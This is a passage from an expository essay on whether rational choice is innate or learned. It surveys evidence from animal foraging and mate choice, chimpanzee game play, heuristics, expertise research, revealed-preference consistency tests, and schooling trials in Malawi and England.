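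This simple example is not the researchers' own. Prey A gives 2 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, B gives 3 units and takes 2 minutes, and C gives 4 units and takes 3 minutes. The animal can't look for other food while it eats, so it should subtract the value of that time from the energy it gains. Suppose that B is common only when food is plentiful, and that a minute is worth 1.2 units when B is around and 0.8 units otherwise.

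| Prey available | Value of a minute | Energy minus value of time | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | A: 2 − 1.2 = 0.8; B: 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 | A |
| B and C | 1.2 | B: 3 − 2.4 = 0.6; C: 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 | B |
| A and C | 0.8 | A: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2; C: 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 | C |

The animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. An observer who recorded only these choices would say its preferences were circular, but any animal whose choices were not circular would get less energy.

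An earlier model had a similar result for a different reason. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) shows that an option can affect an animal's decision even when the animal does not take it, because it insures against a run of bad luck. A bird might reasonably gamble on an unpredictable patch only when there is a reliable one nearby to fall back on.

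These animals may not be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that transitivity is a condition on preferences at a single time, and these choices happen at different times with different prospects. If we describe the options as "C when food is scarce" and so on, the cycle disappears. The same kind of redescription made Maurice's holiday preferences consistent, but here it is substantive because the model specifies in advance which differences matter and by how much. The foragers are maximising something, but a list of which prey they prefer to which would not show what it is.

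### How consistent animals are

Some of the best evidence for the selection argument comes from fruit flies. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) studied how male flies chose between females from different inbred lines. The males' choices ranked the lines in a single transitive order, and choosing this way led to more offspring. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* also found no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or in probability.

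Results from the worm *C. elegans* are more mixed. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choosing between bacterial foods behave as if they were maximising utility. This is a harder test than transitivity between pairs because it also depends on how much of each food is on offer. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a clear cycle among three smells. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but they preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm was consistent and the cycle came only from pooling worms with different preferences.

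They found the most reliable cycle by adjusting the doses until they got one. Worms in soil may rarely meet that combination, in which case the inconsistency does them almost no harm and there is almost no selection against it. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes cases like this, where selection may have caused an inconsistency only indirectly, from cases where it may have favoured the inconsistency itself, as in the foraging models.

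In *Intransitivity of Preferences in Honey Bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave honeybees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed both in how much nectar they held and in how far a bee had to reach to get it. He found intransitive preferences, which he took to support the idea that bees compare flowers with each other instead of giving each flower a value of its own.

Gustafsson gives a human example of how comparing options in pairs can produce cyclic preferences. Someone who likes sweet coffee but wants to eat less sugar can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she chooses the smaller number each time. But she can taste the difference between one and three, so she chooses three. Similarly, a bee that ignored small differences in depth might choose the fuller of two flowers when their depths were similar, and the shallower one when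 their depths were far apart.

Some of these findings may have a less interesting explanation. Experimenters can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to try them repeatedly, and this can change how hungry it is. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) compares this to someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because her hunger changed between choices.

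In one experiment, starlings chose between a large amount of food after a long delay and a small amount after a short one. During training the birds also had a decoy, a third option with a worse ratio of food to delay than either of the others. There were two decoys, and one gave more food over a session than the other. A bird looks irrational if a decoy that is worse than both options changes how it chooses between them.

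In one group of six birds, the preference for the larger, slower option tended to be stronger with the decoy that gave less food, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In another group of six, the researchers gave the birds extra food to make up for the difference between the decoys and detected no effect. A null result in six birds is weak evidence on its own, but in a separate experiment without decoys, changing how much the birds ate was enough to shift their preference. Hunger is therefore the best explanation of these results, and researchers should rule it out before concluding that bees or any other trained animals are inconsistent.

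### Chimpanzees close to equilibrium

A consistent animal might still be bad at predicting others. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, using a version of matching pennies. Two players at touch screens each chose Left or Right. The Matcher won if they chose the same side, and the Mismatcher won if they chose different sides. Neither knew the other's payoffs at the start. Six chimpanzees played, according to Caltech, in mother-and-child pairs. Kyoto University reports that 16 of its students and 12 villagers from Bossou in Guinea also took part.

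The researchers varied the Matcher's prizes. Suppose that matching on Left is worth 3 to the Matcher and matching on Right is worth 1, while the Mismatcher's prize is the same on both sides. If the Mismatcher chooses each side half the time, the Matcher does best by always choosing Left. To prevent this, the Mismatcher should choose Right three-quarters of the time. Then Left wins 3 a quarter of the time and Right wins 1 three-quarters of the time, so both are worth 0.75 on average and the Matcher has no reason to favour either. By the same reasoning, the Matcher should choose each side half the time, because the Mismatcher's prizes are equal. So in equilibrium, changing the Matcher's prizes affects only what the Mismatcher does, which most people find surprising.

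The chimpanzees behaved almost exactly like this. In the three games, the equilibrium frequencies of Right for Mismatchers were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, and the chimpanzees chose it with frequencies of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.79. Humans played only the last game, in which the chimpanzees were on average 0.02 away from equilibrium and the humans were 0.135 away. The gap remained when the researchers compared only each group's first 400 trials.

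Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be better at this kind of competition. Under the cognitive tradeoff hypothesis, language and other human abilities displaced older capacities for noticing patterns, which chimpanzees have kept. Young chimpanzees also keep practising competition while human children move towards cooperative play. The researchers cite a chimpanzee called Ayumu, who remembered where numbers had been on a screen better than people did. But Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, quotes a reply by Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson, who point out that Ayumu had practised extensively and the people not at all. In at least one later study, people matched him after moderate practice.

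The same objection applies to the games. The chimpanzees had used touch screens in other experiments, and comparing equal numbers of trials does not remove that advantage. They may also have known their opponents' habits well. Martin and colleagues reply that being related should have made the chimpanzees less competitive and so moved them further from equilibrium, but this does not address familiarity. Low stakes are a less likely explanation, because the villagers, who played for high stakes, played much the same way as the students, who played for very little.

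In the researchers' statistical model, chimpanzees differ from people in that they adjust more strongly to an opponent's recent choices (the analysis excludes a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which they strongly favoured one side of the screen). A player can get close to equilibrium this way without any idea of what the opponent is thinking, so the result does not show that chimpanzees work out the equilibrium. If evolution gave chimpanzees an advantage here, it seems to be in learning.

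### Why people might be less consistent than other animals

The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks it is unsurprising that people violate the axioms of rational choice more than other animals do. In the abstract that lukeprog (2012) quotes in *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, he argues for three reasons that the axioms are easier for a creature with a simpler mind to follow.

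Stanovich calls the first reason contextual complexity. People take in more of the situation around a choice, so the same object can mean different things to them. For example, a guest might choose an apple over a mango when there are plenty of both, but take a mango when only one apple is left, because taking the last one would be rude. Manners don't affect a starling's choices. The second reason, symbolic complexity, is that people also value actions for what they stand for. Someone may vote to express the kind of person she is, although she knows that her vote will almost certainly make no difference. Finally, people evaluate their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't, and what he does may depend on which desire is stronger at the time.

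The guest and the voter look inconsistent only to someone who leaves out part of what they care about. The smoker is a better example of incoherence, because he may choose one way in the morning and another in the evening without any change in his circumstances, and regret half of his choices. If Stanovich is right, some of the inconsistency observed in people comes from abilities we would not want to lose.

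The comparison between species is also not entirely fair, because an animal has usually had many trials with every option before the experimenter records its preferences, while a person often answers an unfamiliar question once. Some of the animals' consistency could therefore come from their training.

### Simple rules that suit an environment

Gerd Gigerenzer argues instead that selection has given minds a collection of simple rules, or heuristics, each of which works well in a particular kind of environment. This is known as ecological rationality. For example, a person using the take-the-best rule to judge which of two cities is larger might first ask whether only one of them has a team in the top football league. If so, she chooses that city and stops. If not, she goes on to her next-best clue.

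Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explain why she may do better by ignoring some information than by using all of it. The average squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts: the square of its bias (how far off it is on average), its variance (how much it changes from one sample of experience to another), and noise that nobody can remove. Suppose a crude rule is always off by 2 in the same direction, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. A more flexible method has no bias, but its variance is 9 because it picks up accidents of the few cases it has seen. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the crude rule has less than half the average squared error of the flexible method.

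With enough experience, the variance of the flexible method would shrink, and it would become more accurate than the crude rule. The crude rule is best for creatures that have to act on few examples, as animals and people often do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that bias and variance sum in this way only if we measure error by its square. If every miss is equally bad, however large, they combine differently.

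Gigerenzer has a good case that selection would favour rules like these over explicit calculation. It is less clear that this makes people rational in the decision theorist's sense. A rule that suits one environment, such as always carrying an umbrella in October, can fail in another, and the rule doesn't specify when to drop it. Schuck-Paim and colleagues describe a view on which such mechanisms give the best results on average in the environment where they evolved or the individual acquired them, and they note that costly mistakes still occur in particular cases.

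People have changed their environments faster than evolution could supply new rules of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that human societies preserve and add to a large store of information, which each person learns only imperfectly. On this account, instead of fixed behaviour, selection favoured brains that could adapt behaviour to the circumstances, largely by copying other people, which is much faster than waiting for genes to change. The drawback is that people are credulous and can copy a stupid habit as easily as a useful one.

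## The view that rational choice is a learned skill

The selection argument works only where bad choices do enough harm to eliminate the people or habits responsible for them. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon, who later helped found an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, argues that selection pressure has been too weak for most human goals. She compares people pursuing their goals to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him towards the right ones. Similarly, most ways of pursuing a goal achieve very little, and people who don't search for the effective ones are unlikely to come across them.

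Her essay starts with the example of a man who wants only to be the best comedian ever and prepares by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. He has a goal in the sense that he talks about it, looks for activities that seem to fit it, and will be disappointed if he fails. But Salamon points out that having a goal in this sense does not make people ask what exactly they are trying to achieve, find out how others have achieved it, test several methods, and focus on the ones that work. They mostly act from habit or do something they associate with the goal. For example, many people train for years to enter a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries.

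Some of these habits might be reasonable, because looking for a better method takes time. Someone who types one letter a month need not learn to touch-type. This defence is much weaker for the people who don't compare salaries, since a few hours' research could affect their income for decades.

Salamon also thinks that knowing what to do is only part of the skill. A visitor to a tall building may know that its glass floor is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Walking across it often enough may remove the fear, but people do not automatically train their reactions this way.

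The essay's examples and analogy make the view plausible, but they don't measure how common these failures are. Salamon guesses that perhaps 5% of people reason abstractly well enough to see the use of her methods once someone points them out. If that were true, most people could not learn the skill from an explanation alone.

### Mindware

The eight-year-old lacks knowledge, among other things, and Stanovich thinks the same is true of many adults who choose badly. He calls the missing knowledge "mindware", a term from the cognitive scientist David Perkins. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* defines it as the rules, procedures and strategies that we use to think rationally.

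Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, describe a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of the people who don't have it. When asked how likely a randomly chosen person who tests positive is to have the virus, people most commonly answer 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive and only one of them has the virus.

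A mistake like this can lead to a bad choice even if the woman compares her options perfectly. Suppose the untreated disease has a utility of −100 for her, and a treatment always works but has side effects with a utility of −10. If she thinks she has a 95% chance of being infected, going untreated has an expected utility of −95, so she takes the treatment. With the correct probability of 2%, going untreated has an expected utility of −2, so she should refuse the treatment.

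Learning can also make people's choices worse. Stanovich and West count astrology as knowledge that impedes rational thought. And someone who has the right mindware may not use it. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard give the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, although they can do the arithmetic. Stanovich and West attribute such errors to a tendency to accept the first answer that comes to mind.

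They also argue that intelligence does not guarantee rationality. In the studies they cite, intelligence correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with success on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, so it accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the variance (the square of the correlation). But when Stanovich and his colleagues combined many tasks into one long test of rationality, scores on it correlated at 0.695 with a set of IQ-type tests, which accounts for nearly half of the variance. Ritchie (2017) regards this as a serious blow to the claim that intelligence tests miss rationality.

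Ritchie's objection is a good one, but it does not show that mindware is unlearned. People learn every word they know, yet vocabulary is closely related to intelligence, probably because intelligent people pick up more words from the same conversations and books. They may pick up more mindware in the same way.

### The parts of a decision

Someone can have all the mindware she needs for weighing her options and still choose badly because she never thought of the best one. The perfectly rational agent of economics avoids this problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, this agent has complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to work out which is best. A commuter whose usual bus has become unreliable has to think of other ways to travel and find out about them before she can compare them.

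| Part of the decision | What the commuter does | Relation to expected utility theory |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a choice | Realises that she need not take the 8.10 bus just because she always has | Outside it |
| Framing | Asks how to get to work on time, rather than which bus to catch | Outside it |
| Generating options | Thinks of an earlier bus and of the train | Outside it |
| Estimating likelihoods | Judges how often each would make her late | Partly inside: her probabilities must be consistent, but they may still be inaccurate |
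| Comparing | Weighs the value of each outcome by its probability | Inside it |
| Carrying out | Sets her alarm and leaves in time | Outside it |
| Reviewing | Keeps track of how often she is late | Partly inside: there are rules for revising beliefs, but she has to collect the evidence |

Suppose that arriving late is worth 0 to her however she travels. Arriving on time is worth 10 on the 8.10, 8 on the earlier bus, because she loses some sleep, and 9 on the train, because it is more expensive. The 8.10 is late 30% of the time, and the other two are each late 5% of the time. The expected utilities are then 7 for the 8.10, 7.6 for the earlier bus and 8.55 for the train.

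If she thinks only of buses, she will take the earlier one, and a decision theorist who knew only about the buses would find nothing wrong with her choice. But she loses 0.95 by overlooking the train, more than the 0.6 she would have lost by choosing the wrong bus. Most of the steps on Salamon's list, such as finding out what has worked for other people, fall outside the theory.

Decision theory sets a standard for choices, so this is not a defect in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but they don't help anyone decide how to teach it to a child.

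The standard also does not specify how long to deliberate. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the prize were not worth the effort. He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, but suspected that doing so would lead to paradox.

People who are very good at a particular kind of decision may not compare options at all. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews and found that they usually thought of only one option, not the pair the researchers had expected them to consider (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). The commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation, imagined carrying out the plan it suggested, and adjusted the plan if they foresaw a problem.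 They considered another plan only if they could not easily fix the first. Their skill was mainly in generating a good option and foreseeing how it would turn out.

### Practical wisdom

Some philosophers have compared this kind of expertise with virtue and with practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to judge well how to act. Annas (2012), in *Practical Expertise*, distinguishes expertise from routine, although both can look effortless. A commuter who takes the same bus every day has a routine. An expert taxi driver may seem to drive just as automatically, but she will change her route if there is an accident ahead. A review of Annas's book *Intelligent Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a tennis player who has practiced enough to act without deliberating but could explain her decisions afterwards.

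One of Kahneman and Klein's examples is difficult for this account. Nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. So there were good reasons behind the nurses' judgements, as Annas would expect, but the nurses needed help to find them. Stichter argues more generally in *Ethical Expertise* that research on expertise conflicts with Annas's description of skill.

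Matt Stichter thinks virtues are skills, while Annas thinks they only resemble skills. Both hold that virtue requires practical wisdom, but Tanaka (2024), in *On Virtues and Skills*, notes that neither classifies practical wisdom itself as a skill. Their work therefore gives more support to the view that people learn to act well through practice than to the view that good judgement is just another skill, like carpentry.

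A common objection to calling virtue a skill is that skill requires only the ability to act well, whereas virtue also requires the motivation to do so. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, replies that this difference disappears when we judge the performer instead of the performance. For example, a surgeon who operates brilliantly when she feels like it and carelessly otherwise is not a good surgeon.

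Aristotle noticed a related difference between craft and practical wisdom that matters even for decision-theoretic rationality, which puts no limit on what an agent may want. In a craft, he says, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident, while in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A tennis player who deliberately hits the ball into the net has lost none of her skill, but an agent who deliberately takes the option she thinks worse, all things considered, is being irrational. So if rational choice is a skill, it must include a settled disposition to use it.

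Another difference, according to Annas herself, is that people can develop skills separately, whereas the virtues are unified because practical wisdom concerns a person's life as a whole. Whether we should expect good choosing to be one general competence too depends partly on how people acquire it.

### When experience teaches

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitions go wrong, while Klein studied experts whose intuitions were usually right. They agreed that skilled intuition develops only when the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and people have enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback.

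People can learn a skill even in an uncertain environment. Poker meets both conditions because players can learn to recognise good bets, although they will lose some of them. Long-term political forecasting does not meet both conditions. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, not the experts.

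A review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. If they are right, good judgement looks more like a collection of separate skills than the unified practical wisdom that Annas describes.

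In some environments, feedback teaches people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his predictions came true.

Even accurate feedback may have no effect. When Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident in his assessment of the next candidate.

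Kahneman and Klein are writing about intuitive judgement, but deliberate choices depend on feedback too. The commuter finds out every morning whether she is late. This feedback is prompt, but one morning is weak evidence of whether she chose well. The 8.10 has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being on time five days running, so even after a week she might wrongly conclude that it was reliable. Her choice of career is harder still to learn from, because she will make it only a few times, may not know for years how it has turned out, and will never see how the alternatives would have gone. If rational choice is a learned skill, we should expect people to be better at choosing buses than careers.

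### Plott's discovered preferences

Experience might also teach people what they want. The economist Charles Plott proposed this as the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024) that, on this hypothesis, each person has coherent preferences but biases can influence her choices when a task is unfamiliar, and that with enough practice and strong enough incentives, her choices come to reflect the preferences she had all along. Davidson interpreted his experiment similarly when his subjects' circular preferences disappeared over several sessions.

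Kahneman objected that Plott was assuming rationality to be "latent" whenever he could not observe it. He compared this to a theory of vision that explained only illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, and this error shows that we also use blur to judge distance in clear weather. Kahneman thought psychologists should likewise explain good and bad choices together.

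Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis by giving people repeated experience of the same tasks for real rewards. Violations of expected utility theory often persisted. This counts against the hypothesis, although a defender could always say that the subjects needed more practice or more money.

Kahneman later told Sugden about informal observations that suggest Plott may be right in some cases and wrong in others. In one problem, people imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they have lost either their ticket or its price in cash. Some would buy a ticket after losing the cash but not after losing the ticket, although the loss is the same. When Kahneman asked about the ticket first and then the cash, people often changed their answer from not buying to buying. When he asked in the opposite order, they said they would buy in both cases. Both orders led to the same answer,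 as we would expect if people were discovering a preference they already had.

But when people gave conflicting answers to a problem about saving lives, depending on whether the question mentioned lives saved or lives lost, they did not know which answer to keep. In cases like this, there may be no preference to discover. Practice could still make someone consistent, but it would do so by giving her a new preference.

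### Binmore's conditions for equilibrium

The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) gives learning a similar role in games. In *Why do people cooperate?*, he says that game theory predicts behaviour fairly well if the problem is simple and clearly presented, and the players have adequate incentives and plenty of time to learn by trial and error. He does not expect it to work for beginners. He writes that "we do not automatically behave rationally when confronted with novel problems", and thinks that when we do behave rationally, it is largely because we can learn.

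One of Binmore's examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play. After about ten rounds, their play is close to the equilibrium, in which both defect. Binmore also cites two surveys of experiments on related games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. Both surveys found that 90% of subjects end up contributing nothing.

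Binmore thinks that beginners bring habits from everyday life, where people meet again and can punish those who don't cooperate. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a contribution game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. The Orma contributed generously, although nobody in the experiment could punish them for keeping their money. On Binmore's account, they were following a strategy they had learned for a different game.

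His account explains the ultimatum game less well. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money and reasoned backwards, the responder would accept any positive amount, so the proposer would offer as little as possible. People don't play like this, and their behavior changes little over ten or so rounds.

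Binmore replies that the game has other Nash equilibria. For instance, if the responder will refuse anything below 40%, the proposer's best response is to offer 40%, and the responder cannot do better than accept it. People who already follow a norm of roughly fair division may therefore be close to an equilibrium and have little to learn.

This is a legitimate answer, but it makes Binmore's view harder to test. He can say that players who change their behaviour are learning to play an equilibrium, and that players who don't may have been near one already. To make a testable prediction, he would need to say beforehand which equilibrium he expects.

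### Does learning require rationality to begin with?

The view that people have to learn to choose well faces an obvious difficulty. To learn from a late bus, a commuter must notice that she is late, prefer being on time, and change what she does as a result. She seems to be already using the skill she is supposed to be learning. If she learned that skill too, she must have had similar abilities before that, and so on without end. So it seems that some rationality must be natural.

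The usual reply is that simple reinforcement is enough to start with. Suppose a pigeon gets 3 grains for pecking a red key and 1 grain for pecking a green one. Each key starts with a weight of 4, and each grain the pigeon gets from a key adds 1 to that key's weight. The chance that it pecks a key is that key's share of the total weight. After ten pecks at each, the weights are 34 and 14, so the chance that it pecks red has risen from 50% to 71%. It has learned to favour the better key without comparing the keys or having any beliefs about them.

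This stops the regress, but it requires the learner to have some natural tendencies. Nobody taught the pigeon to try both keys, to find grain rewarding, or to repeat what had brought grain before. These tendencies fall far short of maximising expected utility. If the red key stopped giving grain, a person who understood what had happened would stop choosing it at once, but a pigeon following this rule would peck it about 30 more times, on average, before it was as likely to peck green as red.

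The core can even work against rational choice. Reinforcement strengthened the physician's trust in his intuitions about typhoid. In one of Salamon's examples, people still find ice cream rewarding when they know it is bad for them. Part of learning to choose well is learning when not to follow these responses.

Proponents of the skill view disagree about how much of rationality people have before they learn. Binmore's account requires only a capacity to learn, so people could lack coherent preferences until they have practised. On Plott's hypothesis, people have coherent preferences from the beginning, and practice only helps them act on those preferences. If Plott is right, people learn the skill of acting on their preferences, but they already have much of what decision theorists mean by rationality.

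## How consistent people's choices are, and whether schooling or heredity explains it

Plott and Binmore disagree about how coherent people's preferences are before much practice. Economists can measure coherence without knowing what anyone wants, by checking whether a single set of preferences could explain all of a person's choices.

### The revealed-preference test

Suppose a woman has 10 coins a day to spend on apples and pears, and the prices change overnight.

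| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 apples and 2 pears |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 apples and 4 pears |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for 8 coins and spent the other 2 on an extra apple. She bought Monday's basket instead, so she seems to like it better. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for 8 coins, with enough left for an extra pear, and she chose Tuesday's basket, which suggests the opposite preference. No utility function can give each basket a higher value than the other.

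This reasoning assumes that she always wants more fruit. The test would be useless without an assumption like this, because someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything without being inconsistent.

Economists call the condition she violates the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Under this axiom, someone who pays more to get one thing instead of another should never choose the second when the first costs no more (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022, *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*). The axiom also rules out longer cycles, in which the conflict appears only after several purchases.

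The usual consistency score, which the economist Sydney Afriat devised, measures how serious the violations are. To calculate it, we pretend the shopper had less money than she did and find the point at which her choices stop conflicting. With only 8 coins, the basket she turned down each day would have taken all her money, so her choices would no longer show that she preferred what she bought to something cheaper. Since 8 is 80% of 10, her score is 0.8. A person who never violates the axiom scores 1. In symbols, a purchase of basket *x* at prices *p* counts as a preference for *x* over *y* only if *e*(*p·x*) is greater than *p·y*, and the score is the largest *e*, up to 1, at which these preferences contain no cycle.

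Another measure, the Houtman-Maks index, is the largest number of a person's choices that are consistent with each other. The shopper gets 1 out of 2, because either purchase is consistent once we drop the other. Somebody who makes one expensive mistake in 20 choices can do well on this index but badly on Afriat's score, and the reverse can happen to somebody who makes many trivial mistakes.

A test with only a few choices is easy to pass by luck. Nitsch and colleagues simulated people choosing at random and found that 91.8% of them violated the axiom at least once in 20 choices, and more than 99.9% did so in 40.

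A perfect score also doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose an experimenter asks people to divide money between two accounts and then tosses a coin to decide which one pays out. Someone who always puts everything into the left-hand account will score 1, even if the right-hand account would give him the same chance of a prize twice as large. So the score measures whether preferences are coherent, which is only part of decision-theoretic rationality.

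### Age and wealth

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry asked university students and children aged about 7 and 11 to choose between bundles of snacks and drinks. The seven-year-olds were often inconsistent, but less often than if they had chosen at random. The eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the students.

Children can make some sensible choices earlier than this. According to research reviewed in *Developmental risk sensitivity theory*, children become able to identify and choose the option with the higher expected value between the ages of 5 and 7, although children and adolescents generally take more risks than adults. Choosing the better of two gambles is easier than keeping a series of choices consistent, so it makes sense that this ability develops first.

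Eleven-year-olds have had four more years than seven-year-olds to attend school, grow up and spend pocket money. The difference in how consistently the two groups choose therefore fits the view that consistency develops naturally about as well as the view that children learn it.

Adults also differ in how consistent their choices are. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave more than a thousand members of a Dutch survey panel 25 choices about dividing money between two accounts with equal chances of paying out. People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. Much of this association remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and personality.

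An experiment with 25 choices cannot show whether consistent people get richer because they waste less, since intelligence could make people both more consistent and wealthier. *The role of intelligence in decision‐making in early adolescence* (Flouri, Moulton and Ploubidis, 2018) found that among 12,514 British eleven-year-olds, the more intelligent children made better decisions in a gambling task and adjusted better to the risks, even after allowing for other differences between the children.

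### School support in Malawi

D'angelo (2018) describes a study by Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and his colleagues as an attempt to find out whether people are born rational or whether education can make them more so. The study was a randomised trial among girls at 33 public secondary schools in Malawi. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, the researchers paid a year's tuition and fees for girls in randomly selected classrooms and gave them a cash stipend if they stayed in school. The support was worth about $70 per student.

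Four years later, the researchers asked girls from the ninth and tenth grades to make choices about money, some involving risk and others involving waiting longer for a larger payment. Ninth graders who had received support scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group on the risk choices and 3.1 points higher on the time choices. J-PAL gives these as increases of 4% and 3.7%, so the comparison group must have scored about 0.83. The support had no detectable effect among the tenth graders.

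Comparing the two grades helps to show what caused the improvement. Both received the same money, but it made little difference to tenth graders' schooling and a large difference to that of ninth graders, who had just moved from free primary schools to secondary schools that charge fees. J-PAL reports no change in dropout or total years of schooling for the sample as a whole, but ninth graders with support were 8.3 percentage points less likely to drop out and more likely to pass the national examination at the end of tenth grade. The researchers' earlier abstract, *Can Financial Education Support Increase Economic Rationality?*, reports that support raised the pass rate by 12.9 percentage points for ninth graders and 4.6 for tenth graders. Consistency improved in the grade where schooling improved, which suggests that the schooling, and not the money alone, was responsible.

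This comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had clearly planned it in advance, since an effect that appears in only one of two groups may be due to chance. They first registered the trial in May 2016, the year after the follow-up survey began (AEA RCT Registry, 2016), so the registration is weak evidence of what they intended before any results came in.

It is also unclear what the girls had learned. Kim (2014), in *The Impact of Conditional Cash Transfers on Human Capital Development*, reports that the support raised cognitive ability by 0.215 standard deviations. But J-PAL reports that changes in cognitive ability, personality and economic preferences account for only about a third of the improvement in decision-making. Some of the rest might come from understanding the test better. The researchers based it on Choi and colleagues' method, in which people choose a point on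 a diagram. Nitsch and colleagues warn that this can be hard for people who are not used to reading diagrams. A girl who had spent longer in mathematics lessons might misread fewer diagrams without having more coherent preferences.

Even if schooling caused the whole improvement, it added only about 3 points to a score of about 83. The trial provides little evidence about what produced the original 83 points. Some of them come from the scoring method, because even a person choosing at random would usually score well above zero. The rest might be due to earlier schooling, ordinary development, or years of buying things at the market.

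### An extra year of school in England

In 1972 England raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for anyone born on or after 1 September 1957. *Education, Dietary Intakes and Exercise* reports that the proportion of people who stayed in school until at least 16 jumped clearly at this cutoff, but the proportion who stayed until 17 did not change much. The reform therefore gave many people one more year of school and few people more than that. People born just before and just after the cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their choices would probably be due to the reform.

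Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019), in *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, surveyed 2,700 people born within 36 months of the reform's cutoff date and had each make 25 risky choices for real money. They found that the reform had raised people's education, qualifications and income, but they found no effect on people's decisions or the quality of those decisions.

### Why the two studies might differ

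An effect as large as the one in Malawi may have been too small to see in England. Many English pupils would have stayed until 16 anyway, and the Cato Institute's *Does Education Matter?* estimates that the reform added only about half a year of schooling. If a full year raises the score by 3 points, people born after the cutoff date would score about 1.5 points higher on average than those born before it.

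Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 14 points. With 1,350 people on each side of the date, the standard error of a simple comparison would be 14 × √(2/1,350), or about 0.5 points. But people born before the date are also older, and allowing for a separate age trend on each side roughly doubles the standard error to 1.1 points. A difference of 1.5 points would then be less than one and a half standard errors, and the researchers could easily have missed it.

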